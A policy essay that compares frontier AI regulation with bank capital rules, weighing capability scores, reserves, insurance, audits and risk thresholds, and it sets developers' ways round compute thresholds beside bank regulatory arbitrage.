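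A compromise is to raise each result to a power before weighting it and take the corresponding root at the end. With squares, the hacker gets 59 and the generalist 50. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average, and higher powers move the score closer to the highest single result. The case for a power above 1 is that harm probably rises steeply with skill. A model that gets each step of a ten-step attack right half the time completes about one attack in a thousand. At 90% per step, it completes about one in three.

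No weighted sum accounts for abilities that are more dangerous together. Epoch AI notes that a cyberattack requires both finding a weakness and exploiting it, so one model that is good at both is more dangerous than two models that are each good at one. A sum counts the two cases the same. The most defensible design is probably a separate limit for each domain that applies whatever the total, plus a limit on the sum to catch models that come close to several limits at once. This gives up some of the simplicity that makes a single score attractive.

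### When tests wear out

All these methods need tests that can still separate models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too near the maximum for it to separate them. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought two of the four benchmarks in their trial, MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, might already be at or near saturation in 2025.

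By the end of 2026, AI had reached or come close to the maximum score on several difficult tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit real flaws in the software that runs code inside a web browser. As recently as June, Epoch AI had counted ExploitBench among the new, unsaturated benchmarks that showed how far Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5. The two models had looked about equal on older cyber tests because both scored close to the maximum.

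The Joint Research Centre formula gives 4.90 for perfect results on all four benchmarks, and o3-mini had 3.11 by January 2025. An obligation tied to that score would stop rising at 4.90 however dangerous later models became. The Epoch index has no formal maximum, but a saturated benchmark adds almost no information to it. On ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a model scoring 160 on the index should get about 96% and one scoring 170 about 99%. That ten-point gap is most of a year's progress, but it shows up in only a handful of questions, some of which may have wrong answer keys.

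Even the highest achievable score on a benchmark is a matter of judgement. For its cyber index, Epoch AI set the ceiling for CyberGym at 95%, because about 5% of the tasks were described too vaguely to solve. It suspects that this ceiling was still too high. It set the ceiling for ExploitGym at 65%, after the benchmark's creators estimated that 60% to 70% of the software flaws in it allowed the kind of attack the test calls for. Hobbhahn and colleagues would leave such decisions to the regulator.

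They also recommend reviewing the benchmarks, cut-off and testing instructions every six months. Under their method, a new benchmark changes the averages, spreads and weights, so every score changes and the regulator has to retest the reference model to find the new cut-off. If the developer has withdrawn that model, the regulator needs another one. Item response theory handles new benchmarks better because it uses models that have taken both the old and new tests to keep scores on the same scale. That makes it the better starting point for a legal score, provided the new tests measure the same ability as the old ones. If a regulator replaced an outdated mathematics test with a hacking test, the calculation would still produce a score, with no warning that it now measured something different.

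## What a higher score would require of a developer

A bank's score determines how much capital it must have, which it can raise by selling shares or keeping its profits. An AI regulator with a perfect capability score would still have to decide what to require of the developer. The requirement has to be able to increase with the model's danger, and increasing it has to make the public safer. The main candidates are money (a reserve or insurance), independent testing, audits, security against theft, and limits on who may use a model. Existing laws already impose several of these duties, but mostly in full or not at all.

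### A reserve that rises with danger

The most literal translation of bank capital comes from Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI. In an online post in 2026 he proposed that developers hold a reserve equal to a share of their token revenue, meaning what customers pay for a model's output. The share depends on how capable the model is and how much of its output someone can formally prove correct:

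| Type of model | Evidence of safety | Reserve as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with narrow limits | Proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General frontier model, audited | Passes standard tests and strong outside testing; some proofs | 5–10% |
| Highly capable black box | Autonomous, with reasoning that no one can verify | 20–35% or more |

A developer with $10 billion of token revenue would free between $1 billion and $3 billion in reserves by moving a model from the bottom row to the middle one, which is the incentive the scheme is meant to create. Chatwell compares AI companies with bank trading desks before 2008, when risk managers had little power over traders. The companies' own safety researchers receive part of their pay in company shares, which gives them a reason to go along with the race. A reserve would attach a financial cost to the risks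 they warn about, and investors would put a lower value on a company whose models needed a large reserve. Chatwell expects developers to spend longer on each model as a result, but to keep racing.

A commenter objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas people worried about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, but replied that money is something policymakers can control and "probably the only stick they have to hand". He also argued that fines would work less well, because companies wouldn't set money aside for them in advance.

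This is a reasonable reply, but it gives up the idea of a cushion. The reserve becomes a charge on dangerous models, and revenue is a poor base for such a charge. A developer would owe nothing for a dangerous model that it gives away for anyone to download or uses only internally, because it earns no token revenue from either.

Another problem with copying the banking rule exactly is that a developer funded by shareholders already has a high capital ratio in the banking sense. Its assets, however, may be chips and its own models, which could be worth little after a disaster. An AI reserve would have to consist of assets that the company could sell quickly and that wouldn't lose value when the company does.

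### Insurance and its limits

Insurance would let the market set the percentages. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has reason to inspect the developer, charge more for bad practice and turn away the worst cases. But insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the inspections can outweigh the moral hazard when a firm is already less careful for another reason, such as knowing that it could never pay for the damage. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, favours a legal mandate that covers only catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers, ideally as a mutual that they own together.

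A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI claims that legal liability "scales automatically with the risk", which would make a score unnecessary, but liability scales only as far as the firm can pay. A developer worth $100 billion loses everything whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. An article in Lawfare proposes to narrow this gap by making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't cover. The law also has to impose the liability. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's SB 53, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, does not focus on making companies liable for harm.

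The coverage that markets might provide is small compared with the possible harm. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which already spread the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. Part of the fee would depend on the developer's score on an independent index of safety practices.

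The proposal assumes that the fund loses an average of 2% a year and that investors want an additional return of four to six times that, which makes the fee 10–14% of the fund. Five developers paying about $10 million each could then support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. That is less than the $1 billion of damage at which California's law counts a single incident as catastrophic. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even that is far below the cost of a pandemic.

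Compulsory insurance can also restrict who may operate. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability cover to dock at nearly every major oil terminal. A regulator could similarly refuse a licence to an uninsured developer. Insurers would then decide which models are too dangerous, and while they are pulling back from AI, the rule could amount to a ban.

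### Audits, security and access

The other duties should prevent damage, whereas money pays for it afterwards, but they are harder to measure out in units. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four assurance levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and at the highest the auditor can rule out serious deception. The paper recommends level 1, the best current practice, for frontier developers in general. For the most advanced developers, it recommends level 2, which gives the auditor deeper access to internal information, as a near-term goal.

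A rising score could move a developer from a level 1 audit to a level 2 audit, but no further, because Brundage and colleagues judge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A bank can meet a doubled capital requirement at a higher cost, but a developer whose score called for a level 4 audit could not comply. The regulator would have to waive the audit or forbid the model.

The reliability of an audit also depends on who chooses the auditor. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, therefore prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer backs its assessment with its own capital.

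Unlike most safeguards, securing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stops a thief whatever the thief wants the model for. It doesn't stop customers from misusing the model. Its benefit also doesn't rise smoothly with spending, because a single successful theft is enough for the developer to lose control of the model permanently.

Limits on access are easier to grade. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal from October 2026, points out that company thresholds regulate developers but barely address who downstream may get a dangerous capability. The proposal would reuse the same thresholds and tests to sort users into tiers of access.

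*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's estimated harm for how the model is released. It estimates the yearly harm the model would add if anyone could use it through a public interface, then multiplies by a factor for the actual form of release. The factor is 1 for public access, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

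Suppose a model would add $4 billion a year to cyber damage under public access and the regulator tolerates $1 billion (both figures are invented). The developer then needs a form of release with a factor of 0.25 or less, perhaps serving only vetted customers. If its next model would add $8 billion, the factor must be 0.125 or less. The requirement tightens in proportion to the potential damage, much as a bank's capital requirement rises with its risk. But nobody knows the factors. Anterola and colleagues call theirs illustrative and say the evidence on how well restricted release works is the weakest part of their model.

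### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, combines testing, audits and limits on use in a much more detailed borrowing from Basel. The scheme covers models that companies run internally for research, testing and production, which current rules barely reach. It has three measures. The one that corresponds to risk-weighted assets is

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

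where C is the effective training compute in FLOP, A is autonomy and R is reach. Both A and R run from 0 to 1. An A of 1 means that the model is as autonomous as the most autonomous system in the industry so far, and R compares how many users and other systems the model can affect with the figure for the most widely deployed model. The product is meant to indicate how much damage a misaligned model could do. No test of dangerous capabilities enters the formula, so it inherits the weakness of compute as a proxy.

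The next measure counts the hours that experts have spent on red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing:

Cumulative Red-Team Hours = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

Here hᵢ is the number of hours worked by team i, ιᵢ is a weight of up to 1 for the team's independence, and αᵢ is a weight for its access to the model. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, permission to fine-tune the model 0.7, an interface with raised usage limits 0.4, and an ordinary interface 0.2. The last measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and records how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and in long tasks.

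Mehta works through a hypothetical Model X, a research agent with about 400 users inside a large AI company. It took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a range from 0.55 to 0.85 because the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do. Its reach is 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.25. Reach is low because only staff use the agent, but not close to zero because the agent can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. The central estimate is 3.15 × 10^25 weighted FLOP. But the scheme uses the top of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10^25 and puts Model X in the top tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. Incomplete disclosure has doubled the score, which is a good feature because it gives a company a reason to reveal more.

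Three teams have tested the model:

| Team | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X falls short on both, with 588 hours and a score of 0.62. The company must restrict the agent's outgoing network connections to an approved list, cut off its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit, and stop adding users or tools. It must also arrange more independent testing before anyone reconsiders the tier. Mehta stresses that all the thresholds are illustrative.

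One weakness in the example is that autonomy is measured relative to the industry's leader. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous, Model X's upper value would drop from 0.85 to about 0.43, and its score would fall to 3.2 × 10^25, well below the top tier, although the model hadn't changed. The regulator would have to keep lowering the tier's boundary to prevent this. Another weakness is that a developer can easily supply missing hours itself. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, and its owner's red team could make that up with about 1,370 hours of work, or less than four weeks for ten people. The order for independent testing guards against this in the example, but the 1,000-hour minimum alone does not.

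More importantly, the scheme has no equivalent of the 8% capital requirement for banks, which makes it a tier system with a more elaborate way of choosing the tier. Mehta writes that riskier deployments should have "proportionally larger buffers", but in the example a developer must apply a list of controls when a model's score crosses a boundary. The example doesn't show how many more hours of testing a developer must do if the score rises by a tenth.

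### Where the comparison with capital breaks down

Early calls to learn from bank regulation were about its international organisation. Prakash (2024) reported in *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* that Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, argued in January 2024 that AI needed the kind of global coordination that financial regulators had achieved. An analyst told Verdict that assuming financial regulation would fix AI risked "trying to fit a square peg through a round hole".

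A case study of the Basel accords, written to inform standards for AI and biosecurity, found that agreement had taken many years and had depended on earlier bank failures and a shared idea of what a banking crisis looks like. Its author was not keen on seeking a Basel-like standard for AI in the near term. None of this shows that risk weights would suit AI. Whether they would depends on what capital does in a bank.

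Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. A bank with 12 of capital can survive a loss of 10 whether it comes from company loans, fraud or a lawsuit. This makes a single total workable and errors in the weights less serious. If the weight on mortgages is too low, the capital held against company loans can cover the difference.

AI safeguards don't substitute for each other in this way. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't prevent hacking, so extra protection in biology can't make up for a regulator's underestimate of the hacking risk. Two models with the same total score may need entirely different safeguards. A regulator could reasonably use the total to set the level of general duties, such as testing hours, depth of audit and insurance, but it has to use the separate scores for each domain to choose specific safeguards.

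Another difference is that a bank's audited accounts must match its loans with funding, so leaving out a loan creates a discrepancy that auditors can look for. Mehta acknowledges that capability has no such accounting identity. A developer can miss or hide a dangerous ability without creating a discrepancy elsewhere in its records.

Mehta lists other limits of the analogy. Investors and trading partners constantly reassess a bank's risk, and no market does this for AI companies. AI capabilities change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years, so supervisors would have less time to think. When banks' capital proves too thin, a central bank can act as lender of last resort and lend on a vast scale to stop a panic, but no institution could do anything comparable after a misaligned system had spread. Much of the harm from a bank failure is lost money, which a government can replace,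 but it can't replace people killed in a pandemic.

Mehta also raises the objection that such a scheme could give false assurance, because its measures are estimates built on other estimates. The answer is that the scheme copies the function of the Basel rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises would test the measures before anyone trusted them. This is a good argument for running the pilots, but not yet for attaching legal duties to the results.

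Bank supervisors put limited trust in ratios. Hernández de Cos, who heads the Bank for International Settlements, said in May 2026 that the bank failures of 2023 had mostly qualitative causes, such as poor governance and weak management. *Early supervisory intervention is key to heading off bank failures* (Roland, 2026) reports that he concluded rules alone were unlikely to catch such problems in time.

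### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the reverse approach, in which a regulator first sets a risk threshold, meaning how likely a harm of a given size may be, and then works out which capabilities would exceed it. Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under American aviation guidance, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats an annual risk of death to a member of the public from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

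Under this method, the regulator sets the risk threshold and experts map how a capability could lead to harm. Together these show the capability level at which the risk becomes too high. Suppose society will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that AI helps someone carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, and that ten groups a year try. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 100,000. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from using the model, the limit for the remaining group rises to 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold therefore depends on the safeguards and can't be determined by ranking models by ability.

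This approach could also supply the weights that a capability score lacks. If the same limit on expected deaths or damage applies to hacking and biology, the regulator no longer has to guess which hacking result is as alarming as a given biology result. Koessler and colleagues add that setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see the test results and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

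Risk thresholds are hard to apply because nobody can measure these risks well. No practical experiment could detect a change of 1 in 100,000 in the success rate of bioweapon attempts. A company also has a reason to produce low estimates, and the regulator has to make hard judgements about the value of lives and how much benefit justifies a risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

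Later research has made the calculations more explicit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates expected harm separately for each scenario, again from the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, so that the result can be compared with a risk threshold. Anterola and colleagues apply this kind of model to cyber risk, starting from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to justify any number for biology. For AI that speeds up AI research, they based the threshold on how fast AI is progressing instead of on expected harm.

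Companies and regulators have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk either. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes the lack of widely accepted criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 20% on defining its risk tolerance. The developer had described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds to that definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that most company thresholds capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors such as who might attack.

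### Proportionate duties and fixed limits

Under the risk-weighted capital rule, a bank may make as many risky loans as it likes if it has enough capital. A purely proportional AI rule would likewise let a developer release a model that helps amateurs make a pandemic pathogen, provided that the developer had paid for enough testing and insurance.

Requirements that rise gradually with the score suit harms that are frequent, limited and recoverable, such as fraud and routine hacking. More testing and tighter access should reduce incidents, and insurance can compensate the victims. If the regulator sets the requirements too low, it will see losses mount and can raise them. Developers of weaker models face few requirements, and developers gain little from keeping a model's score just below a threshold.

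A fixed limit is better when even one event would be unacceptable, when the damage would far exceed what the developer could pay, or when nobody can undo the decision, as with publishing a model's weights. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms. Some nuclear rules tighten the limit much faster than the harm grows. The Dutch limit allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people but only 1 in a billion for one that kills a thousand, which makes it ten thousand times stricter for a hundred times as many deaths. AI companies have accepted the principle of fixed limits too. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR in which nine of twelve company policies included conditions for halting deployment.

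Many industries use both kinds of rule together. An activity can't go ahead if its risk is above an upper limit, whatever it would cost to make it safer, and it needs no further safety measures if its risk is below a lower limit. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). An AI version could put an upper limit on each dangerous capability and let requirements for testing, audits and insurance rise with a weighted score only in the middle range, where a wrong weight is least likely to be disastrous. Critics of ALARP say it is vague because people can argue endlessly over what is reasonable. A score could help by giving developers in the middle range a schedule of duties to look up in advance.

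## Moving activity to where the weight is lowest

Developers who can look up a schedule of duties in advance can also see where the duties are lightest. Banks have had such a schedule since 1988.

Suppose a bank can make two company loans of 100, both with a risk weight of 100%, so each needs 8 of capital. The first borrower is financially sound, and the bank earns 1 a year on the loan after funding costs. The second is riskier and pays more interest, so the bank earns 3. The return on capital is 12.5% on the first loan and 37.5% on the second, which gives the bank a reason to prefer the second. If the riskier loan had a weight of 300%, it would need 24 of capital and its return would also be 12.5%.

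The higher interest partly compensates for losses that will come sooner or later, but the owners don't bear all of those losses. Suppose the shaky loan earns 3 a year for nine years and loses 30 in the tenth, for a net loss of 3. If the owners pay themselves the profits each year, they collect 27 and then lose only their 8 of capital, while depositors or the state lose the other 22. The owners make a net 19, compared with 10 from the safe loan.

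Moving activity to where the weight is lowest is the simplest form of weight arbitrage, and it involves no deceit. A bank can also rename an asset to get a lower weight, or move it to a company whose assets the rule doesn't count.

### Choosing the riskiest asset in a class

In a review of Basel I's effects for the Basel Committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues noted that banks could weaken the rule's effect by shifting to riskier assets within the same weight class. Finer classes, such as those Basel II based on credit ratings, reduce the differences in risk within each class but don't remove them.

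Ratings tend to miss differences in when borrowers default. Suppose a bank can choose between two kinds of loan. On both, an average of 2% of borrowers default each year, and the bank recovers nothing from them. About 2% default every year on the first kind, while on the second nobody defaults for nine years and then 20% default in a recession. A bank with 8 of capital per 100 of loans easily survives if it holds the first kind, but fails in the recession if it holds the second. The second kind also pays more interest, because investors dislike the risk of losing money at the same time as everyone else, which economists call systematic risk.

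Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos (2018), in *Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives*, tested whether banks seek out systematic risk. They combined supervisors' confidential records of who held large shared loans with data on the loans' ratings and interest rates, covering 739 loans and 165 American banking groups from 1995 to 2010. Banks with less capital chose loans with more systematic risk. When a bank's ratio of capital to assets was one standard deviation (about two percentage points) lower, the systematic risk of its new loans was 13.7% higher, and their interest rates were about 0.05 percentage points higher than those on loans of the same rating. The pattern held with the crisis years excluded.

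An extra 0.05 percentage points on a loan funded with 8% capital adds 0.6 points to the return on that capital, without changing the capital requirement. The result is a correlation, so other lenders may simply have offered weak banks the worse loans. But insurers, who face similar rules, behaved similarly. Iannotta and colleagues cite a study in which insurers bought 75% of the lowest-yielding new bonds in the top regulatory class and 82% of the highest-yielding.

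Sometimes the regulator's weight is plainly wrong. European rules gave a weight of 0% to an EU government's bonds in its own currency, so a bank needed no capital for either Greek or German bonds, even though Greek bonds came to yield much more. Acharya and Steffen (2014), in *The “Greatest” Carry Trade Ever?*, studied the listed banks in the EU's stress tests. Supervisors had published these banks' government bond holdings for five dates between March 2010 and June 2012. Acharya and Steffen also estimated exposures from share prices, since a bank whose shares rise and fall with Italian bonds probably owns some.

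Viral Acharya and Sascha Steffen found that European banks had borrowed short-term to buy the bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and kept the difference in interest. Between March and December 2010, as investors grew more worried about these countries, banks increased their holdings of Spanish and Italian bonds. Large banks and banks with little capital had the most exposure. American banks, which didn't benefit from the zero weight, showed no such pattern, and neither did hedge funds or industrial companies.

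These comparisons suggest that the weight mattered but wasn't the only cause. Banks in the five countries mostly held their own government's debt, partly because they preferred domestic debt and partly, it seems, because governments pressed them to. The arbitrage explanation fits best for banks elsewhere in Europe. According to the Spanish research foundation Funcas (2025), later studies confirmed that weaker banks were the most likely to make this trade, which steadied government bond markets for a while but left the banks more exposed to the next shock.

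The zero weight had once looked reasonable. From 2001 to 2006, the returns on Greek and German bonds had a correlation of 0.99, so investors treated them as nearly the same. Investors later stopped doing so, but the weight stayed at zero. Acharya and Steffen suggest that governments may have had a reason to keep it there, because it helped them borrow. A government that buys AI models for its army, or wants developers to set up in its territory, could have similar reasons to leave a weight too low.

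### Renaming an asset or moving it out of sight

David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described more elaborate techniques in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). Suppose a bank lends 100, sells the loans to a shell company and promises to cover the first 8 of losses. American rules treated this promise as risk the bank had kept, and required 8 of capital. If the shell company made the loans itself instead, the same promise counted as a guarantee of 8, and the bank needed only 8% of that, or 0.64. The borrowers and the likely losses were the same in both cases. Jones saw some benefit in this kind of arbitrage, because it let banks keep making safe loans whose weights were far too high.

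*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) documents how banks used a similar gap on a large scale before the financial crisis. They set up shell companies called conduits, which bought loans and securities lasting several years and paid for them by selling short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper. Most of this debt matured within 30 days, so the conduits constantly had to sell more. The amount outstanding doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

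Investors bought the paper because the bank behind the conduit promised to repay it if the conduit couldn't, and the wording of that promise determined the capital requirement. A "credit guarantee" applied even if the conduit's assets defaulted, and required as much capital as holding the assets directly. A "liquidity guarantee" applied only while the assets were not in default. American regulators at first required no capital for it, and later a tenth of the amount for a credit guarantee. Banks defined default so narrowly that the paper would almost always mature before the assets met the definition, so a liquidity guarantee covered nearly the same losses with capital of 0.8 per 100 of assets instead of 8. If those assets earned a profit of 1 a year, the return on capital was 125% instead of 12.5%.

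Accountants tried to close the gap after Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts in similar shell companies, went bankrupt in 2001. The chairman of the American accounting standards board reasoned that if a company holds the risks and rewards of an operation, it "ought to be on your books". By the end of 2003, the board had told banks to include conduits on their balance sheets. But in July 2004, bank regulators let banks permanently exclude the conduits' assets from their risk-weighted assets. The growth of conduits, which had stalled while the rules were in doubt, then resumed.

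The evidence that capital rules were an important motive is fairly strong. Banks with less capital relative to their assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, which reduced their capital requirements, but they didn't issue more paper with guarantees that brought no capital relief. Spain and Portugal didn't allow the reduced requirement, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

By January 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion of commercial paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's $91 billion of core capital. ABN Amro's had $69 billion, more than twice its capital. In August, investors became worried about American mortgages and stopped renewing the paper, and by December the total outstanding across the market had fallen to $833 billion. Investors whose paper carried a liquidity guarantee got all their money back. If the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value,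 as Acharya and colleagues assume, the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion. The risk had stayed with the banks, but they held hardly any capital against it.

### Ways round a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a crude weighting scheme, in which every counted operation has a weight of one and everything else has a weight of zero. It gives developers the same options as banks:

| What a developer can do | Counterpart in banking | How far it has happened |
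|---|---|---|
| Put more of the training into reasoning | Picking the riskiest loan in a weight class | Standard practice |
| Stop training just below the threshold | Keeping an asset just inside a lower-weight class | Possible |
| Leave some computing out of the count | Renaming a credit guarantee | Possible; laws differ on what counts |
| Distil a large model into a small one | Moving assets to a conduit | Standard practice |
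| Use more computing after release | Moving assets to a conduit | Standard practice |
| Combine several small models | Spreading assets among shell companies | In use |
| Split spending among affiliates | Spreading assets among shell companies | Possible |
| Keep a powerful model internal | Holding assets where the rule doesn't reach | Possible as avoidance; internal use itself is normal |

Reasoning training did the most to weaken compute as a measure. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Reasoning training has since made models much more capable with little extra compute, according to an article Epoch AI wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the rules. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA-diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on MATH-level-5,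 compared with 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, assuming that o1 was built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. A developer with a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could add 10% for reasoning and reach 9.9 × 10^24, making the model far more capable while keeping it below the European threshold.

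Distillation trains a small student model to imitate the outputs of a large teacher model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If that ratio held for modern models, which it may not, a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could pass on most of its ability to a student trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would fall below every threshold now in law, even though its teacher would exceed them all. Rules typically count only the compute used to train the student, according to Epoch AI. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the smaller Llama 4 models, and other frontier developers increasingly do the same, because small models are faster and cheaper to run.

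Distillation resembles a bank's use of a conduit, since in both cases something the rule counts produces something it doesn't. But the conduit's losses came back to the bank, whereas a student model can spread to people who never had access to the teacher, especially if the developer publishes the student's weights.

Other routes depend on definitions. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^24 for later training, and 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data with another model. President Biden's revoked order counted only the first two, which add up to 9 × 10^24. Europe also counts the synthetic data, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list harder questions. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated part count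 twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training? American states could answer these questions differently, so a model might fall under the law in one state but not in its neighbour.

Some capability comes from computing that training thresholds don't count. A reasoning model does better with more time to think about each question, and better still with tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think o3-mini is unlikely to have reached 10^26 FLOP. Developers can also run many small models together on one task, and the small size of each model doesn't guarantee that the group is harmless.

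People have worried since before o1 that developers would stop just below a threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper from a developer of mostly smaller models, warned that developers might game the number instead of reducing risk. That warning is based on incentives, not on a known case. The leading developers currently have little to gain from stopping below the European threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts their models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times that threshold. Companies whose next model would land close to a threshold anyway have more reason to stay below it.

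Developers already do several things that weaken the threshold, but they would do most of them without any law. The conduit study suggests how researchers could tell when developers are trying to avoid the law. They could check whether training runs cluster just under 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, whether companies near a threshold distil more than companies far from it, and whether they distil less where the law counts the teacher's compute. Knowing the motive would help predict what will happen when the duties become more expensive, though it hardly matters for public safety, since a dangerous model below the threshold escapes the duties either way.

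A weighted capability score would close some of these routes. Reasoning training, distillation and tools improve test results, so a distilled model that performs as well as its teacher would get the same score, however little compute was used to train it. But abilities that nobody tests would have a weight of zero, as Greek bonds did. Two models with the same biology score could also differ in how much they help with the one step where most would-be attackers fail.

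Arbitrage may be less common than in banking because borrowers pay banks extra for taking risk, while AI customers pay for useful work and the danger is mostly a by-product. Few customers would miss a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more infectious. But many pay for coding skill that hackers also need, and developers want models that speed up AI research. Developers would therefore have the most reason to game the risk weights for cyber and AI research.

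### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a regulator has to choose which models to test before it has any test results. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, proposes that developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities and that the regulator restrict only those with worrying results. Without the threshold, every new model would need expensive tests, which start-ups could least afford. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release, when it may be too late.

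In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a Californian policy report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that training compute is also hard to disguise. Any reasoning model does better with more time to think, but given the same time, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. Disputes over what to count usually won't matter, because training runs often differ by factors of ten. They consider distillation a real obstacle, and propose extending rules against dangerous uses to distilled models where necessary, while sparing developers duplicate paperwork for similar models. They recommend capability tests as the step after the compute filter.

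Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI also sees compute as a useful filter, because the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing first in the models with the most compute.

These arguments are convincing for using compute as a filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, someone wastes money on a test. Missing a dangerous small model is worse, but other checks can be used to look for those. The arguments don't support duties that rise in proportion to compute, because every flaw in the compute count would then change a developer's duties, and developers would gain from each operation they moved out of the count.

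A filter also has to be updated as the technology changes. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls "frontier model" a moving label that laws define by compute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November to a proposed American cut-off of 10^25 FLOP because it could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. His concern is reasonable, since a smaller developer may use only 1% as much compute as the leaders. But a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would miss more of the small models that distillation has made capable. Arnold and Bernardo warn that an outdated threshold can cover too much and too little at the same time, and they call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy.

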